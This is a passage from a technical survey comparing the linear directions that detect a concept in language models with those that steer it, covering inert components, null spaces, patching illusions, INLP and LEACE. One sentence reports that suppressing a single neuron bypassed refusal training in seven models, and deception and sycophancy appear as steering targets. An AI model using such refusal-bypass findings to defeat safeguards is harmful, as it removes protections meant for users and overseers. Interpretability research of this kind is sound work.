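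To compare directions at the same side-effect budget, Sadeghi and Becker steered with each direction at six strengths and recorded the average Kullback–Leibler divergence on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. They set the budget at the divergence that the mean difference caused at one modest strength, a tenth of the activation's length in Llama and Qwen and a hundredth in Gemma. This came to between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats. They then estimated each direction's steering effect at that divergence by interpolating between the two nearest strengths. They interpolated in the square root of the divergence because, for small pushes, divergence grows with the square of the strength.

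The budget changes the comparison substantially because it allows a longer vector for a direction that disturbs neutral text less per unit of length. Near the best truthfulness and sentiment probes, the allowed length was 1.3 to 1.5 times the length allowed for the mean difference. The control is still imperfect, because two vectors with the same divergence on encyclopaedia sentences may disturb the task prompts by different amounts.

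Probing worked best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. For each combination, the next table gives the range of directions within one standard error of the best, and the steering effect at λ = τ as a fraction of the mean difference's effect. The last column comes from a control experiment in which the probe and the steering vector used the same texts.

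| Concept and model | Best for probing | Best for steering | Steering effect at τ | Same, with matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

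For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21 to 64 per cent as strongly as the mean difference at the same level of side effects, so picking a steering vector by its detection score would have been a bad choice. Someone relying on detection scores could also reject a direction that does steer. The clearest case is Gemma's mean difference, which steered both truthfulness and sentiment even though its AUROCs, 0.596 and 0.631 respectively, were not far above chance.

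A sweep over ten layers per model gave the same ordering of the two optima in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer at all. The result is therefore hard to attribute to an unlucky choice of layer, although neighbouring layers of one model are not independent tests and the two best ranges overlapped in four of the 59 cases. The ordering also held for budgets from a quarter to four times the original, with the best steering direction always at 3τ or beyond. Sadeghi and Becker then replaced addition with an operation that rotates the activation toward the direction, and the ordering held in the four combinations where rotation could reach the budget.

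Within this family, the cosine with the mean difference was a useful guide to steering. If the model responds only to the part of the push along Δμ, a direction's relative effect should equal its cosine with Δμ multiplied by the extra length that the budget allows. Over the 14 directions tested, this prediction correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 or higher in every combination. The predicted values were less accurate. In Gemma, the predicted effect for truthfulness at τ was 0.33 and the measured effect was 0.64, probably because a large component of Gemma's mean difference helps with neither detection nor steering and so lowers every cosine with it. Cosines can therefore rank directions that come from the same two ingredients, but the size of their effects has to be measured.

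### The sentiment exception

The best sentiment probe steered 0.99 to 1.11 times as strongly as the mean difference, so one vector at first seemed enough for both reading and steering. But an intermediate direction, chosen on one half of the held-out data, had 27 to 56 per cent more effect than the mean difference on the other half.

In these runs, however, the probe used the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt was the first 24 words followed by the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker estimated and tested the probe on the steering prompts, the sentiment direction at τ steered only 22 to 54 per cent as strongly as the mean difference. The advantage of the intermediate direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56 to 31 per cent in Qwen.

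The control does not simply make sentiment behave like truthfulness. Matching the texts moved Llama's best sentiment probe from 3τ to 32τ, so the 22 per cent at τ no longer describes the best probe. Matching also shortened the texts from which the directions came, which lowered the best AUROC by 0.014 to 0.025. No further run separated the effect of shorter texts from the effect of matching.

Matched texts also complicated the truthfulness result. In Gemma, removing an instruction from the steering prompt cut the effect of the mean difference from 0.56 to 0.19 nats. The direction at τ then steered 1.30 times as strongly as the mean difference, although the best range for steering, 3τ to 10τ, was still beyond the best range for probing. The evidence that steering and probing have different optima is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the mean difference is generally the best steering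 vector. Anyone comparing two published vectors should at least report which texts each one came from and which prompts it was used to steer.

These results concern directions computed by formula. When there are fewer examples than dimensions and the classes are perfectly separable, a logistic-regression probe trained with almost no regularization approaches the maximum-margin direction, which may not belong to the family.

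### Perfect detection of invented entities

Sadeghi and Becker's two vectors at least share their labels. In many other comparisons, the probe detects a property of the question, while the steering vector targets a property of the answer. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 2-2B-it responds to questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. The model made up an answer to about 70 per cent of them. A logistic-regression probe still separated 50 such questions from 50 about real entities, with an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out examples from layer 5 onward.

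They then built three directions. The first was the mean difference between activations for invented and real entities. The second, a detector built from the vocabulary, was the average unembedding row for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" minus the average row for confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". The third, a refusal direction, was the average row for words such as "No" and "cannot" minus the average row for words such as "Yes" and "The".

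Both detectors separated invented from real entities almost perfectly, yet the cosine between them was 0.11. The mean difference had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction, and the vocabulary detector had a cosine of 0.12 with it. For comparison, cosines between random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.02.

The two detectors agreed perfectly on the yes-or-no label but steered the model in opposite directions. Adding the mean difference made the model refuse less often, so it invented more answers. Adding the vocabulary detector cut the share of invented answers from about 70 to about 40 per cent and caused no refusals on 50 real questions.

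The cosine of 0.12 deserves less weight than Galeone and colleagues give it. Their two word lists overlap. "I" counts positively in both directions, "The" counts negatively in both, and "It" counts positively in one and negatively in the other. If all the unembedding rows were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would produce a cosine of 0.11. Galeone and colleagues found cosines between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families and took this stability as a sign of a general regularity. But they used the same word lists for every model, which may explain much of the stability.

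Their own data also do not show that the refusal direction steers better than the vocabulary detector. On a set of 20 invented entities, the model refused 60 per cent of the questions without steering, 85 per cent with the vocabulary detector, and 80 per cent with the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to that detector. The last two figures differ by one question. With so few questions, this is weak evidence that the two vectors steer equally well, but it is no evidence that one detects while the other controls.

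The failure of the mean difference is more informative, though the labels may explain part of the failure. "This entity does not exist" and "the model declines to answer" are different concepts, and a model can represent the first without acting on it. Sadeghi and Becker also tried to steer toward admitting ignorance, but they labelled 4,000 trivia questions by the model's own answers. Most of their positive examples were questions on which the model had already abstained. Adding the mean difference from these labels raised the abstention rate by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model had been wrong and unsure.

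### Why the cosine did not predict steerability

Galeone and colleagues tested whether the cosine between a detector and a steering vector could predict whether a behaviour would be easy to steer, and rejected the idea. In their contrasting case, which concerned output format, Gemma wrapped its output in a code block every time it was asked for JSON. Adding a single direction at layers 20 to 25 stopped this on all 32 test queries, and the same direction, used as a probe, separated wrapped from unwrapped output.

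The cosine between separately built vectors was close to chance for both format, which the vectors could steer, and invented entities, which they could not. Format has a cosine of 1 only when the same vector is used for both reading and steering, so the contrast with the near-0 cosine for invented entities doesn't show that cosine predicts steering. A second format detector, built from activations, was nearly orthogonal to the first.

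The format direction works for both reading and steering because it is the unembedding row for an opening brace minus the row for the mark that opens a code block. As with "king" and "queen", the dot product with this difference at the last layer is the gap between the two tokens' logits (ignoring normalisation), and adding the vector increases that gap. Layers 20 to 25 are the last six of the model's 26, so little computation remains that could make reading and steering differ. A direction that reads a concept well may not steer it well if the model has to act on that concept several layers later.

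The comparison between models gives another reason for doubt. Llama-3.2-1B had a cosine of 0.20 and refused every question about an invented entity, while Gemma, at 0.12, answered most of them. Gemma's cosine was almost the same before instruction tuning (0.1197) as after it (0.1200), but its activations changed substantially. Real entities scored 23.2 higher than invented ones on the vocabulary detector before tuning, whereas invented entities scored 49.8 higher afterwards. The cosine between two unembedding vectors depends only on the unembedding weights, so it cannot reflect a change in activations.

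Galeone and colleagues instead propose a functional check that uses the steering vector as a probe. The format direction detects its behaviour almost perfectly, whereas the refusal direction separates invented from real entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. This check suits anyone who wants one vector for both detection and steering. The evidence that it predicts steerability comes from only two behaviours, and Gemma-3's mean differences are counterexamples because they steered truthfulness and sentiment but detected them poorly.

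### Probes and contrast vectors for values

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, report even lower cosines. They used 1,255 questions about climate change and four values that an answer might emphasise: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and obligations to future generations. For each value, they trained a logistic-regression probe to recognise questions that involve it and computed a contrast vector, the average change in activation when a prompt gives the model a persona that holds the value. At layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine between probe and contrast vector was 0.093 for accuracy and between 0.011 and 0.020 for the other three values.

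Pan and colleagues conclude that the directions that detect a value are not the directions that steer it, and they call the probe directions "causally inert". The cosines between the probe and steering directions cannot support this conclusion, because the two are also built from different comparisons. The probe compares one set of questions with another, while the contrast vector compares two prompts for the same questions. These distinctions can vary separately, since a question about flood insurance may involve social justice whether or not the reply dwells on it. Even two probes, one trained on each distinction, might well be nearly orthogonal.

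Their steering results on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, support the opposite conclusion. A language-model judge compared steered and unsteered replies to 200 questions and chose the one that placed more emphasis on a given value. With vectors of equal length, the judge chose the probe-steered reply in 55.5 per cent of comparisons on the target value and 49.7 per cent on the other values. For the contrast vectors, the figures were 55.2 and 49.4 per cent. Both effects are small, since 50 per cent means no effect, but the probes did as well as the contrast vectors.

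The contrast vectors outperformed the probes only after a correction. The four contrast vectors had cosines of 0.54 to 0.87 with one another, apparently because each contained a general push toward opinionated answers. Pan and colleagues combined the four so that steering toward one value added no component along the other three. This widened the gap between the target and other values from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points. The probes were already nearly perpendicular to one another, and the same correction did not help them. A comparison of two steering vectors for a value should therefore also measure their effects on neighbouring values.

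### When one vector serves both uses

Some vectors both detect and steer a concept well enough that there is no reason to keep a separate vector for each task. For example, researchers use mean differences both to measure refusal and to change it. Galeone and colleagues cite a similar finding by Kazemi and colleagues about single neurons. In seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, suppressing one MLP neuron was enough to bypass refusal training, and that neuron's activity detected harmful prompts about as well as a dedicated safety classifier.

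In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment on admitting ignorance, the best probe and the mean difference were compared at the same side effect. The probe raised abstention on the uncertain errors by 28 percentage points in Qwen, compared with 30 for the mean difference, and both raised it by 18 points in Gemma. There was a clear gap only in Llama, where the probe raised abstention by 32 points and the mean difference by 44.

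Earlier studies, taken together, suggested that logistic regression gives the best detectors and mean differences the best steering vectors, but they used different models, behaviours and measures. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) challenges this rule most directly, by running both estimators through one pipeline on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The rule held for deception and for recognising high-stakes situations. It reversed for sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's false claim, and Bajwa and Poesio attribute this partly to the data. The best estimator for reading still differed from the best one for steering, but the choice of estimator alone did not determine which use a vector suited.

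Their rule for the dose makes the reversal more notable. A coefficient of 1 moves the average negative example to the average positive one. Any vector other than the mean difference can do this only for the component along that vector, so a probe at cosine c to the mean difference is added at only c times the mean difference's length. In the two-coordinate example, the probe's effect on the first coordinate would be 0.55 of the mean difference's, compared with 0.74 at equal length. Sadeghi and Becker's budget tends to do the opposite, since it allowed the probes longer vectors. Two teams testing the same pair of vectors under these two rules could disagree about which one steers better.

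The result of a steering test also depends on which outcome is measured. Bajwa and Poesio measured whether steering changed the model's perception of a situation and whether it elicited the behaviour, and the two measures sometimes disagreed outright. They also found that the layer that steers best can come well before the layer that detects best. If each vector is taken from the layer that suits its use, the two would then differ even if they came from the same estimator and the same data.

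## Finding components that change the angle but not the effect

Two directions used for the same purpose can have a low cosine because their effects differ, or because one of them contains a large component that has no effect. To tell these cases apart, one splits each vector into an active and an inert part, drops the inert part, and checks that the probe's scores or the model's outputs stay the same. The split uses the covariance matrix for a probe and the Jacobian for a steering vector.

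### Splitting a probe

Start with activations from the kind of text the probe will score, and compute their covariance matrix Σ. Its eigenvectors q₁, q₂, … are the principal components, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the activations along qᵢ. A probe with weights w has the component w·qᵢ along qᵢ, which contributes (w·qᵢ)²λᵢ to the variance of the scores. Let w_k be the probe that keeps only the first k components. The correlation between its scores and the original scores is

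√( Σ_{i≤k} (w·qᵢ)²λᵢ / wᵀΣw )

One raises k until this correlation is close to 1, then confirms on new texts that the ranking and the AUROC have not changed. The remainder, w − w_k, changes the probe's angle but has little effect on its scores.

A good probe often puts its largest weights where the activations vary little, because it can cancel noise there. Choosing k by how much of the activations' variance the components explain would therefore be a mistake. In the earlier two-coordinate example, where the noise in the two coordinates had a correlation of 0.9, the best probe was (1, −0.9). With balanced classes, the leading principal component accounts for 90 per cent of the activations' variance but only 12 per cent of the variance of that probe's scores. Keeping this component alone would cut the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.65.

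The same decomposition shows which components account for the difference between two probes. If both probes are scaled so that their scores have a standard deviation of 1, and δ is the difference between their weight vectors, then the variance of the difference in scores is δᵀΣδ = 2(1 − readout similarity). Component i contributes (δ·qᵢ)²λᵢ to this variance. If nearly all of δ's length lies in components that contribute almost nothing, the low cosine has little effect on the scores for these texts.

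### Weights that the training data leave free

Probes are often trained on fewer examples than the activations have dimensions. After centering, 200 activations span at most 199 dimensions, which leaves at least 3,897 unspanned in a model with 4,096 dimensions. If a direction n is in the centered data's null space, adding a multiple of n to the probe's weights shifts every training score by the same constant, which the intercept can absorb. The labels therefore don't determine the probe's weight along n.

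The component of w along n depends on the regularisation. The usual L2 penalty adds a multiple of ‖w‖² to the loss. Any weight along n increases this penalty without improving the fit, so the best value is zero. An L1 penalty, which tends to leave few non-zero weights, generally gives different values in the free dimensions. With no penalty and centred activations, gradient descent never changes the component along n, so it keeps its initial value.

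Suppose two probes trained without a penalty on the same texts learn the same active part, of length 1, but start with independent random parts, also of length 1, in the free dimensions. Their cosine will be about 0.5, and they will rank the training texts identically. They may still rank new texts differently, because the activations of new texts vary in some of the dimensions that were free during training.

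A related problem arises when two laboratories both train probes with an L2 penalty but use different texts. The penalty sets each probe's weights to zero in dimensions that its training sample does not cover, including some that the other probe uses. Comparing the probes requires a third sample from the intended use, preferably with many more texts than dimensions. If only a few hundred texts are available, one can compute the principal components on half of them and measure how much of the other half's variance falls outside their span. If a substantial amount does, the apparent null space is partly due to the small sample.

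### Splitting a steering vector

For a steering vector, the corresponding tool is the singular value decomposition of the Jacobian J, which gives perpendicular unit vectors r₁, r₂, … in activation space, each with a singular value sᵢ. A small step along rᵢ moves the output by sᵢ times the length of the step. The component of v along rᵢ therefore contributes sᵢ|v·rᵢ|, and it is a candidate for the inert part if this product is negligible. To cover many prompts, one can average JᵀJ over them and take the eigenvectors of the average. An eigenvector has an eigenvalue of zero only if it is inert, to first order, on every one of those prompts.

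J has a row for every token in the vocabulary, so calculating all of it takes a lot of compute. Oozeer and colleagues avoided this by training an encoder so that distances between encoded activations match distances between the model's output distributions, then using the encoder's Jacobian instead. They acknowledge that this Jacobian can differ from the model's, so a direction that has no effect on the encoder's output may still affect the model's.

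Another approach is to choose a random weight for each output and take the gradient of the weighted sum. Each backward pass yields one vector Jᵀz, where z holds the random weights, and averaging the products (Jᵀz)(Jᵀz)ᵀ approximates JᵀJ. But 200 passes can reveal at most 200 active dimensions. The rest will look inert even if they aren't, as happens with a covariance estimated from too few texts. If there is only one suspect component n, one can test it without a decomposition by adding a small multiple of n and comparing how far the outputs move with how far they move when a random vector of the same length is added instead.

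Whether a component appears to have an effect also depends on which outputs are measured. A component may not change the next token's logits but still change what attention passes to later positions. If a vector will be used to steer whole replies, the measurement should include later tokens.

The split v = v_active + n derived from the Jacobian is only a hypothesis until an intervention at the steering strength in use, α, confirms it. The test is to run the same prompts without steering, with αv, with αv_active and with αn. If n is inert at this strength, αv_active gives the same outputs as αv, and αn gives the same outputs as no steering. Both comparisons are necessary because n may do nothing alone but change the output once v_active has moved the activation. v_active should keep its reduced length, since rescaling it to the length of v would make the active part stronger than it is in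 αv. The test should also include unrelated text, because a component with no effect on formality may still have side effects.

### What normalisation makes inert

In some models, the architecture guarantees that one direction has no effect on the output. GPT-2 applies LayerNorm to the residual stream before every attention block, every MLP and the final unembedding. LayerNorm subtracts the average of an activation's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies learned gains and biases. Adding the same number to every coordinate changes only the average, which LayerNorm removes, so the input to these components stays the same however large the number is.

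Adding the same number to every coordinate can change a cosine considerably. Suppose a steering vector in GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, has length 1 and coordinates that average zero. Adding 0.036 to each coordinate adds a perpendicular component of length 1. The cosine between the old and new vectors is 0.71, but they have exactly the same effect because LayerNorm subtracts the average. To compare steering vectors in a LayerNorm model, one should first subtract from each vector the average of its coordinates.

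The all-ones component of a probe changes its scores if the average coordinate varies between texts, because a probe normally takes the residual stream before LayerNorm as its input. The component also affects directional ablation and patching along a direction, because both begin by measuring the activation along the vector.

Llama, Qwen and Gemma use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the average, so this result does not apply to them. Both kinds of normalisation, however, suppress changes in an activation's length. Leaving out the learned gains, RMSNorm turns h into √d·h/‖h‖. If ĥ is the unit vector along h, a small step u changes the result by

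(√d/‖h‖) (u − (u·ĥ)ĥ)

Normalization cancels the part of u parallel to h (or, in LayerNorm, parallel to h minus its average), so the next block receives the same input, to first order, with or without that part.

Changing the length of h may still affect later blocks. Suppose h has length 10 and the next block adds a perpendicular vector of length 2, which turns the residual stream by 11 degrees. If steering doubles h, the block still adds a vector of length 2, but this turns the stream by only 6 degrees. A change in length must come after the last block to have no effect. The inert direction also differs between activations, so a single steering vector cannot be parallel to all of them.

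The first-order result also fails when the steering vector is large. Suppose h still has length 10 and the steering vector is at 45 degrees to it. At length 1, the steering vector turns the activation by 3.8 degrees, and its perpendicular part alone would turn it by 4.0 degrees. At length 10, these angles are 22.5 and 35.3 degrees. The parallel part therefore barely affects the rotation at length 1 but reduces it by about a third at length 10. Makelov and colleagues treat LayerNorm as roughly linear because its scaling factor varies little between inputs, but a large steering vector changes that factor.

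### Do most directions have no effect?

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that inert directions make up most of activation space, and that behaviour alone can therefore never single out one steering vector. In their Proposition 1, two vectors are equivalent if they produce the same outputs for every prompt and dose. The proposition assumes that the later layers are differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts vary enough to reveal the concept, and that J has rank at least 1. If Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + βv₀) = Jv for every number β, so to first order infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v.

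The algebra is correct whenever J has a null space, but the assumptions do not guarantee one. The vocabulary is larger than d, so the rank of J could in principle be d, as Venkatesh and Kurapath note. The null space must also be common to all prompts, or a different set of vectors would be equivalent to v on each prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the model's weights fix a common null space, which more prompts would not shrink. In LayerNorm models, the all-ones direction lies in exactly this kind of null space. Their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which have RMSNorm, so the size of the null space in those models has to be measured.

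#### Effects on the graded text

The main experiment covered formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each concept, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama and Qwen on 100 held-out prompts, once with the mean difference v and once with v plus a random perpendicular vector of length 1. Classifiers graded the outputs. With ten random vectors per concept, the average grades differed by a mean of 0.119 standard deviations in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2. The grades also stayed close at steering strengths from α = 0.5 to 3. In another test with 50 random vectors per concept, the mean grade difference ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 and exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten model-concept pairs.

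These differences are about as small as sampling allows, since two independent sets of 100 outputs from the same distribution would differ by 0.11 standard deviations on average. The random vector therefore had little detectable effect in the main experiment, but this may be only because it was short relative to v. Venkatesh and Kurapath do not report the length of v. If v had length 1, like the random vector, the addition turned it by 45 degrees. If v had length 10, the addition turned it by only 6 degrees, and a small difference in grades would be unsurprising even without a null space.

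They also don't tabulate how much v itself changed the grades. They show the unsteered outputs only as the α = 0 points in a plot.

The comparison of v with the first principal component, reported earlier for formality, avoids the problem of a small change in angle. Across all five concepts, the cosines ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, and the grades never differed by more than 0.252 standard deviations. The most striking pair was for sentiment in Llama, with a cosine of −0.54 and a difference of 0.19. (With the principal component's sign reversed, the cosine would have been +0.54.)

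If both sentiment vectors had the same length and the same non-zero effect, and effects added linearly, the part of the principal component perpendicular to v would need to have 1.8 times as much effect per unit of length as v. That would be evidence of a strong sentiment direction perpendicular to v, which is different from finding that random perpendicular directions have no effect. But both vectors may have had little effect on sentiment. Adding only the difference between the two vectors and measuring the change in logits would test whether that difference has any effect.

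Venkatesh and Kurapath found a larger discrepancy when they repeated the perturbation test across topics and genres. For truthfulness and agreeableness, the difference reached about 0.7 standard deviations on prompts of the original kind. They attribute this to higher variance in the classifiers' grades. But the measure divides by the standard deviation, so higher variance would make a given gap in average grades look smaller.

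#### The estimate of the null space

Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate from 200 prompts counts the singular values of the activation covariance that exceed 0.01. They found between 57 and 63 at three layers of Llama, and between 116 and 139 in Qwen. However, the covariance of 200 activations has a rank of at most 199, so at least 95 per cent of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have appeared unused whatever the model did with them. The count also depends on the overall scale of the activations, because the threshold is fixed.

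The paper's null fractions do not follow from its formula, (d − rank)/d. For a rank of 57 in 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives 0.986, but the table has 0.943. All six entries equal 1 − rank/1000, although neither model has 1,000 dimensions. The correct fractions would be larger, so the error does not exaggerate the claim, but the range of 86 to 94 per cent that the paper repeats is wrong.

Even an accurate count would describe the data null space, not the downstream one. Venkatesh and Kurapath's logit measurements come closer to a direct test. They added a perpendicular vector v⊥, of the same length as v, to v and measured the distance between the resulting logits and those under v alone. They then divided this by the distance between the logits under v and those under a random vector of the same length. The ratio was below 1 for every concept, which they interpret as a sign that perpendicular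 additions disturb the model unusually little.

A model with no null space would give the same result. If every direction had an equal effect, the first distance would be proportional to the length of v⊥, and the second to the length of v minus the random vector. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart, so the expected ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The five ratios for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

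The ratios are lower in Llama because v moves the logits further than a random vector does. Let b be the distance v moves them and p the further distance v⊥ moves them. If a random vector also moves the logits by p, at right angles to the change from v, the ratio should be p/√(b² + p²). The table compares this prediction with the published ratios.

| Concept | Qwen, published | Qwen, predicted | Llama, published | Llama, predicted |
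|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Sentiment | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Truthfulness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Politeness | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Agreeableness | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The prediction is never off by more than 0.08, and it does not assume that any directions are inert. If only 59 of Llama's dimensions affected the logits, and all 59 did so equally, a random vector would move the logits about 12 per cent as far as an equally long vector within those dimensions. In the experiments, v⊥ moved the logits 54 to 84 per cent as far as v did in Llama, and 85 to 105 per cent as far in Qwen. These experiments do not show that most of activation space is inert, although small perpendicular additions may well leave a classifier's grade unchanged.

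### Inert components in activation patching

An earlier dispute concerned inert components that nevertheless change the result of an intervention. Makelov and colleagues had shown that a patch can work by combining two components, one that varies but that the network does not use, and one that the network uses but that does not vary. They called this an interpretability illusion because the patch seems to locate a variable that the network carries elsewhere.

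In Makelov and colleagues' test on GPT-2 Small, described earlier, the MLP direction reduced the correct name's logit lead by 47 per cent, but by only 13.5 per cent without its null-space part. In the same kind of test, a direction in the residual stream reduced the lead by 141 per cent, and still by 127.5 per cent without its null-space part. They took this as evidence that the network carries the order of the names along the residual-stream direction.

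Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the test can reject directions that are not illusory. They use the original paper's three-coordinate network, which has activation (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃. The direction that carries the signal, e₃, is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the second vector, without rescaling it to unit length, has only 20 per cent of the effect of patching along e₃.

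This calculation depends on not rescaling the active part. Makelov and colleagues' test scales it to length 1 before patching, and the patch along e₃'s active part then has its full effect. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales and expect this to make the problem worse, but in this network it removes the problem. However, rescaling also makes the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 pass the test. The network has only one output, so the active part of any direction lies along (0, 2, 1), and patching along that line always gives the full effect. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. In GPT-2 Small, the output matrix has up to 768 active dimensions, and the fall from 47 to 13.5 per cent is not an artefact of this kind.

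The reply is still right more generally that a large component in the null space does not by itself prove an illusion. Activations can vary in directions that later layers ignore, and a direction that follows this variation will have a null component even when the network uses the rest of it.

Wu and colleagues also doubted that the GPT-2 case mattered, because patching along the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2 per cent of cases. The logit lead can shrink by half without changing any predictions. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components usually contribute to a prediction, and that three that each removed half of the lead would together reverse it. Both groups are right about their own measure, since a change in logits can be real and still too small to change the answer.

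Later work examines how such interventions affect the network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless departures from natural activations from pernicious ones. A departure is harmless if later computation proceeds as if nothing had been added, and it can be pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or triggers normally dormant behaviour. Harmless departures can lie outside the null space of a matrix. For example, if a later layer uses only the sign of some quantity, any change that preserves the sign is harmless, however large.

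*Whose Effect Is It?* adds a reference value, the effect of patching the entire activation at the same place. To first order, the effects of patching along each of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to this value, so one direction's effect can exceed it only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

How far the effect of changing the activation along a single direction can exceed the whole-state effect depends on the angle θ between the average change in the activation and the direction the output responds to. If that output direction is the same for all inputs and θ is below 90 degrees, the largest possible effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the whole-state effect, and it comes from the direction halfway between the two. The ratio is 1.2 at 45 degrees and 3.3 at 79.7 degrees, the median angle the paper measured just before the output on tasks with two possible answers.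 At 90 degrees the whole-state effect is zero but the halfway direction still moves the output, as in Makelov and colleagues' illusion.

A direction trained to change the output as much as possible will tend toward this maximum. In six small models, excluding one family of tasks, patching along the mean difference gave 0.88 times the whole-state effect in total, and patching along the output's gradient gave 0.93 times. The untrained direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times. This suggests that a mean difference is less exposed to the problem than a direction optimised for its effect, at least in patching. The paper did not test steering by addition.

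The comparison does not identify every illusion. Patching the illusory direction in the three-coordinate network has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state. Patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted reduces the logit lead by 141 per cent, more than the 124 per cent from patching the whole residual stream. *Whose Effect Is It?* concludes that whole-state patching measures how much of an effect the network itself produces, and that it is a matter of interpretation whether to call the rest an illusion or, as Wu and colleagues do, evidence of latent causal structure.

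Output tests on the original data would not distinguish the two directions in the three-coordinate network either. Both the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 and e₃ rank the inputs perfectly, both move the output when added, and ablating either one sets the output to zero. They are interchangeable as long as h₁ and h₃ both equal x. If new inputs made h₁ vary independently of x, only e₃ would still track x.

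## Testing whether one concept is encoded along many orthogonal directions

Two perpendicular probes that both detect formality may rely on two separate encodings of it or on a single encoding that affects both scores. Only separate encodings are usefully redundant, because one could correct errors in the other and would survive if the other were erased. Experiments have found dozens of mutually perpendicular probes for one concept and hundreds of perpendicular steering vectors for one behaviour, but neither count measures how many encodings the model has.

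### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method for removing a concept from a set of vectors. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to detect the concept, and scale its weight vector w₁ to length 1.
2. Replace every activation h with h − (h·w₁)w₁, so that w₁ gives every example a score of 0.
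3. Train a new classifier, w₂, on the projected activations.
4. Project out w₂ in the same way, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

After step 2 the data do not vary along w₁, so the next classifier gains nothing from putting weight there. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that all the classifier directions INLP finds this way are orthogonal to one another. Most of these directions detected the concept when INLP found them.

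Ravfogel and colleagues ran their main test on GloVe word vectors, which have 300 coordinates. They took the 7,500 words furthest toward "he" along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", and the 7,500 furthest toward "she". A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 49.3 per cent after 35 rounds of INLP. A small neural network could still recover the gender label 85.0 per cent of the time, so the procedure had removed only what a linear classifier can use. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the "gender subspace".

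The way they chose the words casts doubt on that conclusion. The labels come from a single direction, the difference between "he" and "she", so a threshold along it separates the two groups by construction. Any other direction that correlates with this one across the vocabulary will also predict the labels to some extent. They did remove ten hand-picked directions, including the one between "she" and "he", and a classifier still reached 80.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 54.4 per cent after ten rounds of INLP. They took this as evidence that word vectors encode gender in many subtle ways. It could equally mean that the ten hand-picked directions missed much of the difference between the two groups' average vectors.

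### One edit removes all the linear information

*LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Here, "better" means a lower expected value of a convex loss, such as the losses used to train logistic regression and support vector machines.

For logistic regression the proof takes one line. Start with all weights at zero and an intercept that matches the share π of positive examples. The gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights is then

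−π(1 − π)Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference. If Δμ is zero, the gradient is zero, and because the loss is convex, no other weights can do better. If Δμ is not zero, a small step along it lowers the loss. For other convex losses, *LEACE* uses Jensen's inequality: the average loss within a class is at least the loss at the class's average score, and if all classes have the same average score, a constant prediction does equally well.

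For a concept with two values, it is therefore enough to remove Δμ. Take any vector p with p·Δμ = 1, let μ be the average activation, and replace h with

h′ = h − [p·(h − μ)] Δμ

The new class means differ by Δμ − (p·Δμ)Δμ = 0. The edit is rank-one because it changes every activation along the same line. Choosing p parallel to Δμ gives directional ablation along the mean difference, apart from a constant shift. LEACE chooses p parallel to Σ⁻¹Δμ, which minimizes the mean squared change to the activations. It measures the concept with the best probe (the filter discussed earlier) and subtracts along the mean difference (the pattern). *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ablating the mean difference is the same operation as applying LEACE when the activations have zero mean and identity covariance.

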